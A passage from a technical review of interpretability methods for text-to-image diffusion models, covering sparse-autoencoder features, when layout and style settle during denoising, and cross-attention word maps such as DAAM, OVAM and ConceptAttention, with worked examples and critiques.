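The encoder matrix W_enc produces one score per feature. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to reduce the squared difference between a and â.

As an invented example, suppose activations have two entries and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that b is zero, the encoder uses the same directions, and the SAE keeps only one feature (k = 1). For a = (3, 4.2), the scores are 3, 4.2 and 5.16, so the SAE keeps the third feature and returns 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.10, 4.13). This describes the activation with one feature and a small error. Training makes no reference to concepts that people recognise,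 so it doesn't establish whether the third feature means "dog".

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained SAEs on the changes that cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.4 make to the image representation, using 200,000 prompts. Activations in the layers they studied have 1,280 entries, and each SAE had 5,120 features, of which 10 or 20 could be active at a position. They trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps of a 50-step run and for three blocks of the U-Net. In the bottleneck, the block with the coarsest grid, the SAEs for the prompted run explained between 50% and 63% of the variance, so the features leave out a good part of what the block does.

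To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and had standard vision models outline and name the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. They then assigned each feature the average of its names' word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings.

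These labels can be used to predict a picture's layout before the picture exists. At each position, the method takes the most active features, finds their word vectors and marks the position as, for example, "palm tree" if those vectors are close enough to the vector for that word. On 5,000 new prompts, bottleneck features from the first denoising step predicted the areas that objects occupied in the finished images with a mean IoU of about 0.26, although the x̂₀ from that step showed nothing recognisable. The score had almost stopped rising by the middle of the run.

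An IoU of 0.26 is modest, since a mask covering the whole image can score about 0.2, as it did on a different set of pictures used by Tang and colleagues. Many objects also tend to appear in the same place, such as roads at the bottom and skies at the top. A useful control would compare the features from one seed with the finished picture from another seed, using the same prompt. If the score stayed near 0.26, the features would contain the typical layout for the prompt and little about the particular run. In the published examples, the predicted masks roughly follow the individual picture, which suggests that the features contain more than the typical layout.

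Cruder measures give similar timings in newer models. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) displays the main patterns of variation in the internal features of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, and finds a stable coarse layout after 20 to 30% of the run. *CAST* (2026) measures how well x̂₀ matches the prompt using CLIP, a model that scores the fit between pictures and text. The score climbs steeply, then starts to level off at 11% of the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2 [dev]. A plateau shows that the prompt's content has become recognisable, but objects may still move after that.

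Tinaz and colleagues then used the features to edit activations, always in the bottleneck. They divided the run into early (the first 40%), middle (the next 40%) and late (the last 20%) stages. To move an object, they added the directions of its features to the activations in one quarter of the image and subtracted them elsewhere. To change style, they added one feature's direction at every position.

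| Stage | Object ends up in the chosen quarter | Picture moves closer to the chosen style | Visual change from the unedited picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

Chance would put an object in the right quarter 25% of the time, so the object edits clearly worked only in the early stage. In the middle stage they distorted the picture and sometimes turned one object into another, as when an attempt to move a book turned a teacup into a book. The style results come from 1,000 prompts, and an edit counted as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept at all. The paper's prose swaps the early and late style figures, so the figures above follow its tables. Early style edits changed the composition drastically without producing the style, and late ones altered only texture.

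The early object edits needed ten times the strength setting of the middle ones. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that information bypasses the edit through the U-Net's skip connections, which directly link its shrinking and enlarging halves, and through the unedited empty-prompt run that guidance requires. The skip connections are a plausible explanation, but the empty-prompt run is a less likely one because the guidance formula multiplies any change in the prompted prediction by w.

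### When does style settle?

The two procedures seem to give conflicting results about when style is settled. In the PCI results, style is among the first features that a prompt word can no longer change. For pictures of a bowl of fruit in SDXL, a style word had practically no effect from about τ = 0.5 onwards. The feature edits, by contrast, failed to produce a style when made early in denoising and worked best in the middle.

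Much of the disagreement comes from how long each intervention lasts. After a prompt switch, the new prompt stays until the end, so a switch at step 10 also covers the middle of the run. Suppose the style word affects the image only during steps 15 to 30 and must be present for most of them. A switch at step 10 would succeed and one at step 25 would fail. The curve would put the deadline near step 20 or earlier, even though the style word had no effect before step 15. A feature edit ends with its stage, so after an early edit the remaining 60% of the run uses a prompt that doesn't mention the style, which may remove it.

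The standards of success also differ. The PCI judge has to agree that the picture is in a given style, such as a sketch. For the feature edits, any rise in similarity counts as success, and the average rise was only 0.021 even in the middle stage. A photograph with some cartoon-like patches would fail the PCI test but pass the similarity test.

The choice of features also favours the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues inspected pictures at the middle step and picked three features, for cartoons, paintings, and beaches with sea and sand. The beach feature hardly represents a style. For the other stages, they used the features whose word vectors were closest to those of the original three. But these vectors come from the names of objects, so an early feature with a similar vector may not control style.

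"Style" may also cover things that settle at different times. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, compared the prompt "a wooden chair" with versions that added an attribute. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the model with the edited features. At each noise level, they estimated how much uncertainty remained about which of the two prompts had produced the latent. The uncertainty vanished early for "in black and white" and "with blue walls" but lasted longer for a window and a cat. Palette is part of what people call style, and here it was settled while much of the content was still undecided.

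Dong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement*, limited the duration of the influence. They used IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a picture serve as a second prompt with its own attention:

Attn(Q, K_text, V_text) + λ · Attn(Q, K_image, V_image)

Setting λ to zero outside a chosen window limits the image prompt's action to that window. The image prompt mainly affected layout and colour in the first 30% of the run, content and style in the middle, and texture and fine detail in the last 30%. Similarity to the style image was highest for the middle window. These results agree with the timing of the feature edits and do not rely on hand-picked features. But the similarity score compares whole pictures, so it can also rise when objects from the style image leak into the result, which Dong and colleagues describe as a common problem.

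Most likely, colour settles early, line and brushwork take shape in the middle, and a prompt has to be in place before the middle to turn the whole picture into a painting. *TRACE* (2026), which restyles existing pictures, makes a similar compromise. It adds noise up to a level of 0.7 and denoises from there, because a higher level could disrupt the layout and a lower one leaves little room for the new style.

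An experiment could settle the matter by testing both interventions on the same model, styles and seeds. The prompt would include the style word only during an early, middle or late window of equal length, and the feature edits would use the same windows. The researcher would choose features separately for each window and scale the edits to change the noise prediction as much as the style word did. One judge would rate all the pictures, and a separate measure would track the layout. If the style word worked when present only in the early window but the feature edits in that window did not, the early features would be the wrong ones. If both worked best in the middle window, the early PCI deadline would reflect the time a style needs to develop. The deletion runs of Sammani and colleagues already provide part of the answer, since they include the concept word only at the start.

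### Why features settle within a narrow range of noise

Many of these curves drop within a few steps, even though each step changes the latent only slightly. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, explain this with methods from statistical physics. Suppose the training pictures fall into two classes, such as pandas and seashores, and the difference between the classes dominates one direction in the data, along which the pictures have variance Λ. In their time scale ᾱ = e^(−2t), so noising shrinks this variance to Λe^(−2t) and adds noise with a variance close to 1. The class is recognisable as long as the first quantity is larger. Generation runs the other way, and a run commits to a class around the time t_S at which the two are equal:

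Λe^(−2t_S) = 1, or t_S = ½ log Λ

They call this change speciation. In terms of the noise schedule, it happens at ᾱ = 1/Λ.

Extending the earlier two-value example to a picture of d = 100 numbers, either all +1 or all −1, shows where the abruptness comes from. Here Λ = 100, so the formula predicts commitment around ᾱ = 0.01. The log odds in favour of the right class average 2dᾱ/(1 − ᾱ). This is 0.2 at ᾱ = 0.001, a probability of 55%. It rises to 2.0, or 88%, at ᾱ = 0.01 and to 22, which is practically certain, at ᾱ = 0.1. At ᾱ = 0.01, a single number gives almost no evidence of the class, but the combined evidence from all 100 is enough to make the right class likely.

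The derivation assumes two classes, one dominant direction, very many dimensions and a perfectly trained denoiser. To test the formula, Biroli and colleagues trained small models on pairs of classes from standard image collections. They stopped a run at time t, made two copies of the latent, finished both with independent noise and used a classifier to check whether the results belonged to the same class. The share of matching pairs rose from one half to one as t fell, and the curves from five datasets looked much alike when t was divided by the predicted t_S. For ImageNet pictures of 16 × 16 pixels, Λ was 3.05, so the formula predicts speciation at ᾱ ≈ 0.33. At 32 × 32 pixels, Λ was 12.11 and the predicted ᾱ was about 0.08, a higher noise level, because larger pictures have more pixels that carry information about the class.

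Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, prove a related result for more than two groups. They add noise to a finished picture for a time t, denoise it again and ask what the new picture still has in common with the old one. If a brown cat comes back as some cat of any colour, then t lies in the critical window for "cat". The window has two ends:

- T_lower, the noising time after which brown cats and cats in general have become nearly indistinguishable
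- T_upper, the time at which cats begin to overlap with everything else

If the groups are round Gaussian clouds, T_lower is at most about the logarithm of the largest distance between the average of a brown-cat group and that of another cat group. T_upper is at least about the logarithm of the smallest distance between a cat group and a non-cat group. If these distances are 10 and 100, the window runs from about 2.3 to 4.6, ignoring the constants in the proof. A window exists only if cats resemble each other more than they resemble other things. When groups are nested, the broadest group is settled first and the narrowest last. The theorem covers somewhat more general shapes, but it also assumes a perfect denoiser.

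Broad and narrow here refer to distance between latents, not to meaning, which helps to explain why black and white is settled before a cat. In the Gaussian case, Handke and colleagues show that a choice between two alternatives resolves when

λ = ‖Δ‖²/v

is around 1, where Δ is the difference between the two average noisy latents and v is the variance of each entry around its average. Suppose removing the colour shifts 4,000 entries of the clean latent and adding a cat shifts 400 by the same amount. At any noise level λ is ten times as large for the colour, so the choice about colour resolves when the signal is much weaker.

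Several results relax the assumptions. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that speciation does not require classes with different averages. It also describes noise-and-denoise experiments on hierarchical data in which the class flips abruptly at some noise level while low-level features change smoothly, so not every feature is settled at a sharply defined time. *Blink of an eye* (2025) covers critical windows in generative models of every kind, including language models that generate one token at a time.

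On large models, researchers have so far tested the general pattern more than the formula. Ramachandran, Lal and Sra (2025), in *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models*, used a statistical test to find the noise level at which noised pictures become indistinguishable from pure noise. They then started DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer for ImageNet classes, from fresh noise at that level. This cut the number of steps from 250 to 175 and changed the FID from 3.42 to 3.37, a difference well within the margin of error. Skipping those steps therefore did not measurably affect the quality of the pictures as a group. This is compatible with the layout being readable at the first step of Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the starting noise can determine where things go in a single picture even if different noise would produce equally good pictures on average.

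*Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) times coarse and fine features separately in diffusion transformers. It compares the outputs of paired runs twice, once after shrinking them to a low resolution and once on the detail that the shrinking removes. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each comparison and takes the curve's halfway point as the commitment time.

Handke and colleagues come closest to a test on a text-to-image model. At each step, they compare how well the noise predictions for two prompts fit the path the run actually takes, and they combine the evidence so far into a probability for each prompt. From this they calculate entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at 50:50 and about 0.47 bits at 90:10. The step where entropy falls fastest marks the decision between the prompts. The method depends on accurate noise predictions at every noise level, and they note that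 adding a phrase to a prompt can change more of the picture than the phrase describes.

In a smaller model trained on ImageNet, the same measure peaked within a limited range of noise levels for most classes, but "tiger shark" was settled at higher noise than "paintbrush". Applying guidance throughout the run moved the decisions towards higher noise. With the same model, prompt and seeds, a feature can therefore be settled at a different point in the run when the guidance scale w is 7.5 than when it is 3.

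## Making a word map from cross-attention

Switching the prompt midway shows how late a word can still change the picture. To find which part of the picture a word changes, researchers usually start from the cross-attention weights, because each weight links one prompt token to one image position. The standard method is DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), which Tang and colleagues developed for Stable Diffusion. It combines the thousands of small attention maps from a run into one heat map per word.

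### The recipe

DAAM has four steps:

1. While the model generates a picture, record the attention weight between the chosen token and every image position, for every head, layer and denoising step.
2. Enlarge all these maps to the same size. The layers work on grids of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 positions, and DAAM enlarges them by bicubic interpolation, which draws a smooth surface through the values.
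3. Add the enlarged maps together, position by position.
4. If a mask with hard edges is needed, keep the positions where the total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total in the map.

If F̃ stands for an enlarged map, then

D[x, y] = Σ F̃[x, y], summed over heads, layers and steps

mask[x, y] = 1 if D[x, y] ≥ τ · max D, and 0 otherwise

This τ is a brightness threshold, unrelated to the time scale τ of the prompt-switching curves. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a 50-step run gives 6,400 maps for each token.

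As an invented example, take a 2 × 2 grid, a single head and two denoising steps.

| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum | Kept at τ = 0.4 | Kept at τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | yes | yes |
| Top right | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | no | no |
| Bottom left | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | no | yes |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no | no |

The highest sum is 1.4, so the cut-off is 0.56 at τ = 0.4 and 0.42 at τ = 0.3. Lowering τ from 0.4 to 0.3 doubles the area of the mask.

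Tang and colleagues also considered using gradients, which measure how much each output pixel would respond to a small change in a word's vector, but rejected them because the calculation needs a separate backward pass through the network for every pixel at every step. DAAM only needs to store numbers the model already computes. Tang and colleagues provide code that also works with SDXL and saves a map for every word of the prompt, including "a".

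### Why even a comma gets a bright map

The threshold scales with each map's maximum, so weakening all the attention equally doesn't change the mask. If we divide every number in the example by 100, the highest sum is 0.014 and the same cells pass the threshold. A word with no effect on the picture therefore still gets a mask. Heat maps have the same problem when each has its own colour scale. Tang and colleagues scaled their published examples this way and warned in a caption that the map for a comma is weak in absolute terms.

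The share of the picture that a word's mask covers under this threshold depends on how evenly the word's attention is spread, not on how much it receives. A comma with a weight between 0.010 and 0.012 everywhere would cover the whole picture. In an early preprint, Tang and colleagues measured this share at τ = 0.4 for 500 pictures generated from COCO captions. Punctuation and conjunctions covered 37% to 44%, most other words 28% to 32%, and numerals and articles only 16% to 19%. They concluded that punctuation and conjunctions influence the picture most, but those masks may be large only because the attention is evenly spread. The published version leaves this analysis out.

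*BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantile instead, keeping a fixed share of the positions, such as the brightest fifth. All masks then have the same area, which makes them easier to compare. But a word without effect still gets a mask, and a large object gets no more area than a small one. Some overlap between masks also arises by chance. Two randomly placed masks that each cover a share p of the picture have an IoU of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.11 when p is a fifth and 0.33 when p is a half.

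Anyone publishing a map can guard against this by reporting its peak weight, averaged over heads, layers and steps, and by using one colour scale for all words in the prompt. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so a bright spot with an average weight near 1/77, or about 0.013, means little, because evenly divided attention would give every token that weight.

### Tests against outlines and human judgement

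Tang and colleagues tested DAAM on 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Half of the prompts were ordinary COCO captions, and the other half were captions with their nouns swapped at random, which described scenes that were probably not in the model's training data. Two annotators outlined each countable noun that appeared in a picture. The 2022 preprint used only 200 pictures.

The comparison included systems trained with hand-drawn outlines (supervised) and without them (unsupervised). The scores are mean IoU times 100, first for the 80 object classes in COCO's outlines and then for all nouns.

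| Method | Ordinary captions, 80 classes | Ordinary captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former (supervised) | 82.0 | 27.4 | 85.0 | 25.9 |
| CLIPSeg (supervised) | 74.2 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 64.5 |
| STEGO (unsupervised) | 42.0 | 61.3 | 38.2 | 56.6 |
| Mask of the whole picture | 21.7 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 24.0 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.3 | 62.7 | 57.0 | 64.7 | 62.6 |
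| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 62.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.5 | 59.6 | 55.9 | 60.0 | 57.1 |

DAAM clearly locates objects, and does so equally well in strange and ordinary scenes. Mask2Former does better on the 80 classes it covers but fails on other nouns. CLIPSeg, which accepts any phrase, beats DAAM in every column, though only narrowly in the last. Among the unsupervised systems, STEGO beats DAAM on ordinary captions when all nouns are included. Tang and colleagues suggest that DAAM leads this group in the other columns partly because it is given the prompt.

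The map for a word like "running" can't be checked against an outline, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate the maps. They sampled 200 word-prompt pairs for each of 14 parts of speech, 2,800 in all. Three raters scored how well each map reflected its word, from "bad" (1) to "excellent" (5), or marked the word as too abstract. Six parts of speech had enough usable ratings, and their averages ranged from 3.4 to 4.2. Adjectives, verbs, nouns and proper nouns scored close to "good", while numerals and adverbs were closer to "fair".

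In a smaller comparison, raters gave DAAM's maps an average of 3.4 and CLIPSeg's 2.5. DAAM did better on verbs, proper nouns and adverbs, with no significant difference on nouns and adjectives. But the raters never saw a map paired with the wrong word, and Tang and colleagues concede that the map for "quickly" might explain "running" just as well. A useful control would be to show some raters the map of another word from the same prompt and measure how far the ratings fall.

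### Words compete for attention

The weights at each image position add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. In the earlier example with "red", "fox" and "snow", "fox" had a weight of 0.665. Suppose we add "wolf" to the prompt, and its key matches the position as well as the key for "fox" does. The softmax then gives "fox" and "wolf" 0.40 each, although "fox" matches the position as well as before. Raw maps for the same word are therefore not directly comparable between prompts with different wording.

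Some weight also goes to tokens that carry little meaning, leaving less for the meaningful words. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied these tokens, called "sinks", in two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 [dev] and Z-Image. In FLUX.1 [dev], a single text position was the strongest sink in about 13% of the attention heads they examined. Suppressing some sink positions had little effect on the pictures' benchmark scores, so a token can receive a large weight and still matter little.

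A word's map can also follow something other than the object the word names. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 2 existing pictures of a carrot next to an aubergine and made DAAM-style maps for the token "carrot". The map fell on the carrot when the prompt mentioned an orange carrot, but on the aubergine when it mentioned a purple carrot. The map still followed colour in pictures with unnatural colours, such as a purple carrot, probably because the text encoder mixes "purple" into the vector for "carrot". These are example maps from an image-classification experiment, so they don't show how often this happens during generation.

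### Similar nouns and spreading adjectives

Tang and colleagues used DAAM to study prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", where Stable Diffusion often draws only one of the animals. They generated pictures for 1,000 prompts of the form "a … and a …". About half the prompts paired nouns of the same kind, such as two wild animals, and the rest paired unrelated nouns, such as a cake and a bus. Both objects appeared in 52% of the pictures for similar nouns and 61% of those for unrelated nouns.

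The average IoU between the two words' masks was 46.7 out of 100 for similar nouns and 22.9 for unrelated ones. High overlap was also a good indicator that the model would fail to draw both objects. It drew both 72% to 78% of the time when the IoU was at most 40, depending on the kind of pair, but 10% to 36% of the time when it was 60 or more.

The overlap between the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" may be a result, rather than a cause, of the model's failure to draw both animals. If the picture contains only a giraffe, the giraffe is probably also the best match for "zebra", so both words' maps fall on it. Scaling each map by its own maximum then makes both look strong. Measuring the overlap in early steps, before either animal is recognisable, would show which comes first. A more direct test would be to force the two maps apart and check whether the zebra appears.

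Typical overlap also depends on the prompts. In another sample of 1,000 COCO captions, the masks of grammatically unrelated words had a mean IoU of 47.5, higher than the 46.7 for similar nouns. For two words that refer to the same thing, such as a noun and its pronoun, the mean was 66.6. An overlap of 46.7 is therefore high for a short prompt with two nouns but ordinary for a full caption.

In the same captions, the maps of adjectives were larger than those of the nouns they describe. The adjective's mask covered 78% of the noun's mask on average, while the noun's covered only 62% of the adjective's. We would expect the opposite if an adjective affected only its noun. In pictures for "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread widely and the shed did not look clean. Changing "rusty" to "metallic" made the shed grey as well, and changing it to "wooden" made the shed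 wooden. In pictures for "a bumpy ball rolling down a hill", changing "bumpy" to "smooth" made the ground flatter, and changing it to "spiky" added blades of grass.

For these comparisons, Tang and colleagues generated every picture in a set with the attention weights from the first prompt. The attention maps stayed the same when the shed changed from rusty to wooden, so the change came from the content of the token vectors. The wide map for "rusty" shows that this content can reach the shed directly from the adjective's token. It can also reach the shed through the token "shed", because the encoder can mix the adjective into that token's vector.

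### Choosing which heads to add up

DAAM weights all heads equally, although heads may respond to different things. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) scored each head against 34 concepts, such as animals and materials. They had a language model list ten words for each concept, then generated 2,100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each head at each step, they measured how strongly the image positions attended to one word from each concept. The concept with the highest average received one vote for that head. They counted votes instead of adding the attention values because typical values differ between heads, and some heads would dominate the sum.

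The scores were tested by multiplying the attention weights of the prompt's words by −2 in one head after another. In a picture of a copper object, the copper look was gone after the 11 heads most relevant to materials were altered. When the least relevant heads were altered first, it remained visible until 71 had been altered. This is evidence that the scores identify heads that affect a concept, because the test changes the picture instead of relying on where the maps are bright.

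In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) then applied the scores to DAAM, adding up only the maps from the heads most relevant to "animals". They generated 100 pictures of ten animals with prompts like "photo of a monkey" and compared the masks with outlines from Grounded-SAM, an automatic segmentation system. The table gives mean IoU times 100.

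| τ | All 128 heads | 20 most relevant | 30 most relevant | 40 most relevant | 30 least relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 66.5 |
| 0.4 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 | 74.1 | 61.7 |
| 0.5 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 63.2 | 46.5 |

Selecting 30 heads beat ordinary DAAM at every threshold, but at τ = 0.4, selecting 20 or 40 did worse than using all the heads. Park and colleagues chose 30 using the same 100 pictures they tested on, so the gain of about two points may not hold for other pictures. The gap of 10 to 21 points between the most and least relevant heads is stronger evidence that heads differ.

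Selecting heads may be more useful for diagnosing ambiguous words, though the evidence here is a single example. For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. The ordinary map for "mouse", which sums over all heads, covered both. The 30 heads for animals highlighted only the rodent, and the 30 heads for electronics highlighted only the device.

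### Maps for words that are not in the prompt

A picture usually contains things that its prompt does not mention. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, extended DAAM to such things with a method called OVAM. For a picture made from "monkey with hat walking", a user can ask for a map of "mouth". OVAM stores the image queries Q from the run, encodes the new text as X′ and passes it through the model's own key projection ℓ_K:

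K′ = ℓ_K(X′)

It then uses K′ in place of K in the attention formula, and the resulting weights are enlarged and summed as in DAAM. If the new text is the original prompt, the result is identical to DAAM's. The formula divides attention only among the words in the new text, so adding "hat" to that text can change the map for "mouth".

Cross-attention can produce a map even for a word that was not in the prompt, such as "mouth". That map can show where the model's internal representation resembles a mouth, but not where the word affected the picture, because it had no effect. The same calculation produces the maps for words in the prompt, so a well-placed map is weak evidence of influence for those words too.

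Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested OVAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 600 pictures from simple prompts ("A photograph of a" and a class name) and 1,100 pictures from COCO captions, which do not always contain the class name. Annotators outlined the main object. OVAM scored 70.4 on the simple prompts and 58.2 on the captions, compared with 66.2 and 48.4 for DAAM. Without a later step that cleaned up the masks, OVAM scored the same as DAAM.

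They also replaced the class name with a trained vector. They started with the vectors for the class name and for the marker that opens every prompt, which tends to capture the background, and adjusted both until the maps matched the outline in a single picture. This took under a minute per class and raised the scores to 82.5 and 69.2. It used a τ of 0.8 instead of 0.4, so the best threshold depends on the token. The trained vector works well for segmentation, but it no longer represents a word, so its map doesn't explain one.

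Chakraborty and colleagues use OVAM to look for social bias. They generate a picture from a prompt that names a profession, then make one map for the profession and another for a gender or race that the prompt does not mention. They treat a high IoU between the masks as a sign that the model has entangled the two concepts. But a doctor in a picture is a person whose gender may be visible, so the maps for "doctor" and "woman" would fall on the same figure even if the model drew men and women equally often. The IoU therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the IoU between "doctor" and "person".

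### Coarse layers and blurred edges

In a 512 × 512 picture, each position on the 16 × 16 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, so even an enlarged map places edges only roughly. The same edge error lowers IoU much more for small objects than for large ones. Suppose a mask is centred on a square object but extends half a grid position, or 16 pixels, too far on every side. The IoU is 384²/416², or 0.85, if the object is 384 pixels wide, but only 128²/160², or 0.64, if it is 128 pixels wide.

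A coarse grid can be more useful than a fine one. In the tests of Marcos-Manchón and colleagues, the 16 × 16 layers alone scored 71.5 on simple prompts and 57.0 on captions, about the same as all layers together (70.4 and 58.2). The 64 × 64 layers alone scored only 40.2 and 26.2. They explain that the coarse layers lie deeper in the U-Net and mainly process meaning. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, added layers in order of resolution, without cleaning up the masks, and found that every layer improved the result. The clean-up may recover some of the edges that the finer layers would otherwise provide.

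The clean-up has two parts. The first multiplies the heat map by a map of summed self-attention, which contains information about how positions group into objects. The second uses a conditional random field to move the mask's boundary to fit edges in the finished picture. Because the boundary is fitted to the picture's pixels, the final outline can look precise even when the attention map is vague.

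Poor outlines have causes other than blur. On captions, DAAM scored 83.0 for cats but 33.8 for bicycles and 22.7 for people. With the trained vectors and the same attention layers, the scores rose to 67.2 for bicycles and 56.9 for people. The choice of vector and threshold therefore mattered more for these two classes than the size of the grid.

### Keeping the steps apart

Summing over steps improves the outlines. Tang and colleagues compared the full sum with maps from only the first or only the last steps and found that all steps helped. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also got the best results from the full sum, though with trained vectors a single step near the middle did almost as well. But the sum hides movement between steps. A word whose attention is on the left half of the picture early and the right half late gets the same map as one whose attention is on both halves throughout.

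Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, built an interactive display that keeps a separate map for each step, summed only over heads and layers. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30 steps, 60 prompts and 16 seeds per prompt. To show how concentrated a word's attention is, they divide its map by its total, which turns it into shares p, and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

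In the 2 × 2 example, entropy (in natural logarithms) falls from 1.17 for the first step map to 1.03 for the second, so attention becomes slightly more concentrated. An even map would have an entropy of 1.39. Dividing a map by its total removes its overall strength, so a comma and a noun can have the same entropy even if the noun receives fifty times the weight.

Entropy does not change if a map moves without spreading or shrinking, so Xiao and Legrady also measure the difference between successive maps. One version adds up the absolute changes, which gives 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 in the example. To compare two words with maps A and B, they display min(A, B) to show the overlap and A − B to show which word is stronger at each position. Both comparisons depend on how the maps are scaled. If one word has 0.30 and the other 0.03 at a position, the difference is large in the raw weights but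 can vanish if each map is scaled separately.

In their displays, the maps are broad and change a lot early on, then change less. In "a red apple on a wooden table", "apple" ends up on the apple and "table" spreads across the surface below it. The published maps for this prompt average 16 seeds, so they may be blurred because the apple's position differs between pictures. Inspecting a single run requires maps from one seed.

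Eight people tried the display in a pilot study and generally rated it as useful. The interface divides every run into four named phases, a number Xiao and Legrady chose for consistency. Most participants identified four phases in the run for a bird on a branch, which shows that they could read the display but not that generation itself has four phases. Xiao and Legrady also warn that users may take the maps as proof of causation.

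## Making concept maps in diffusion transformers

DAAM's method does not work directly on diffusion transformers such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, because their joint attention processes text and image in one operation and each block changes the text vectors.

These changes also rule out OVAM's maps for words outside the prompt, which rely on freshly encoded text. The key projection in the tenth block of FLUX.1 takes text vectors that nine earlier blocks have modified, so a freshly encoded "mouth" is the wrong kind of input. Adding "mouth" to the prompt would fix this, because the model would update its vector along with the others, but the image positions would also attend to it and the picture would change.

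### Raw joint-attention maps

For words already in the prompt, a researcher can still record the attention weights. In joint attention, these form a square table with four parts, because queries and keys can each come from the image or the text. The weights between image queries and text keys control how much each image position takes from each token, as in DAAM, while those between text queries and image keys control what the tokens take from the image. Papers call both "cross-attention", so a caption should specify the direction. Helbling and colleagues define their raw maps with text queries, whereas *Seg4Diff* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) uses image queries.

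Kim and colleagues generated images from 50 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3 and examined the model block by block. Image positions outnumber text tokens by about 40 to 1, but they gave the text far more attention than an even split across all positions would. The ninth block stood out because its value vectors were much larger for text than for the image, so text contributed more there for the same attention weight.

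They then blurred the image-to-text weights in selected blocks and generated the pictures again. When they blurred the blocks where words had lined up well with regions, the pictures no longer matched the prompt, while blurring other blocks made little difference. This is causal evidence that certain blocks carry the prompt into the picture. But like the attention swap of Hertz and colleagues, the blur affected all words at once, so it does not validate any single word's map.

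To make masks, Kim and colleagues average the attention heads of one such block and label each position with the class name that has the highest weight. Their test prompts list the classes in the picture, such as "car mountain sky water". This works for an existing photograph, but someone studying a generated picture can't add "sky" to the prompt without changing the run.

### How ConceptAttention works

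ConceptAttention gets around this by adding tokens that take information from the image but give none back. The user supplies a list of concepts, such as "dog" and "sofa", each a single token. The method then has five steps:

1. Encode each concept with T5, the model's own text encoder, to get a starting vector c.
2. In each double-stream block, apply the learned projections for text to c. This gives a query q_c, a key k_c and a value v_c.
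3. Let the concepts attend to the image positions and to one another, while image and prompt attend only to each other.
4. Update c with the block's own text weights, so that it suits the next block.
5. Compare the attention output of each image position with that of each concept.

With subscripts x for image and p for prompt, and square brackets for joining two sets of vectors, step 3 is

o_c = softmax(q_c [k_x, k_c]ᵀ/√d) [v_x, v_c]

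[o_x, o_p] = softmax([q_x, q_p] [k_x, k_p]ᵀ/√d) [v_x, v_p]

The formula for o_x contains no concept keys or values, so the concepts cannot affect the picture. Step 4 gives the concepts their own residual stream, a running vector to which each block adds its results:

c ← c + α₁ P o_c

c ← c + α₂ MLP((1 + γ) norm(c) + β)

Here P is a learned projection, MLP is a small network within the block, and norm rescales the vector. According to Mazur and colleagues, the scale γ, shift β and gates α₁ and α₂ in FLUX.1 depend on the denoising time and the CLIP summary of the prompt. The prompt can therefore influence a concept vector through both this summary and the image.

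The map for one block is

map = softmax(o_x o_cᵀ)

where the softmax runs over the concepts at each image position. ConceptAttention averages these maps over several blocks. Suppose an image position has the output (1, 2), "dog" has (0, 1) and "sofa" has (1, 0). The dot products are 2 and 1, so the position scores 0.73 for "dog" and 0.27 for "sofa".

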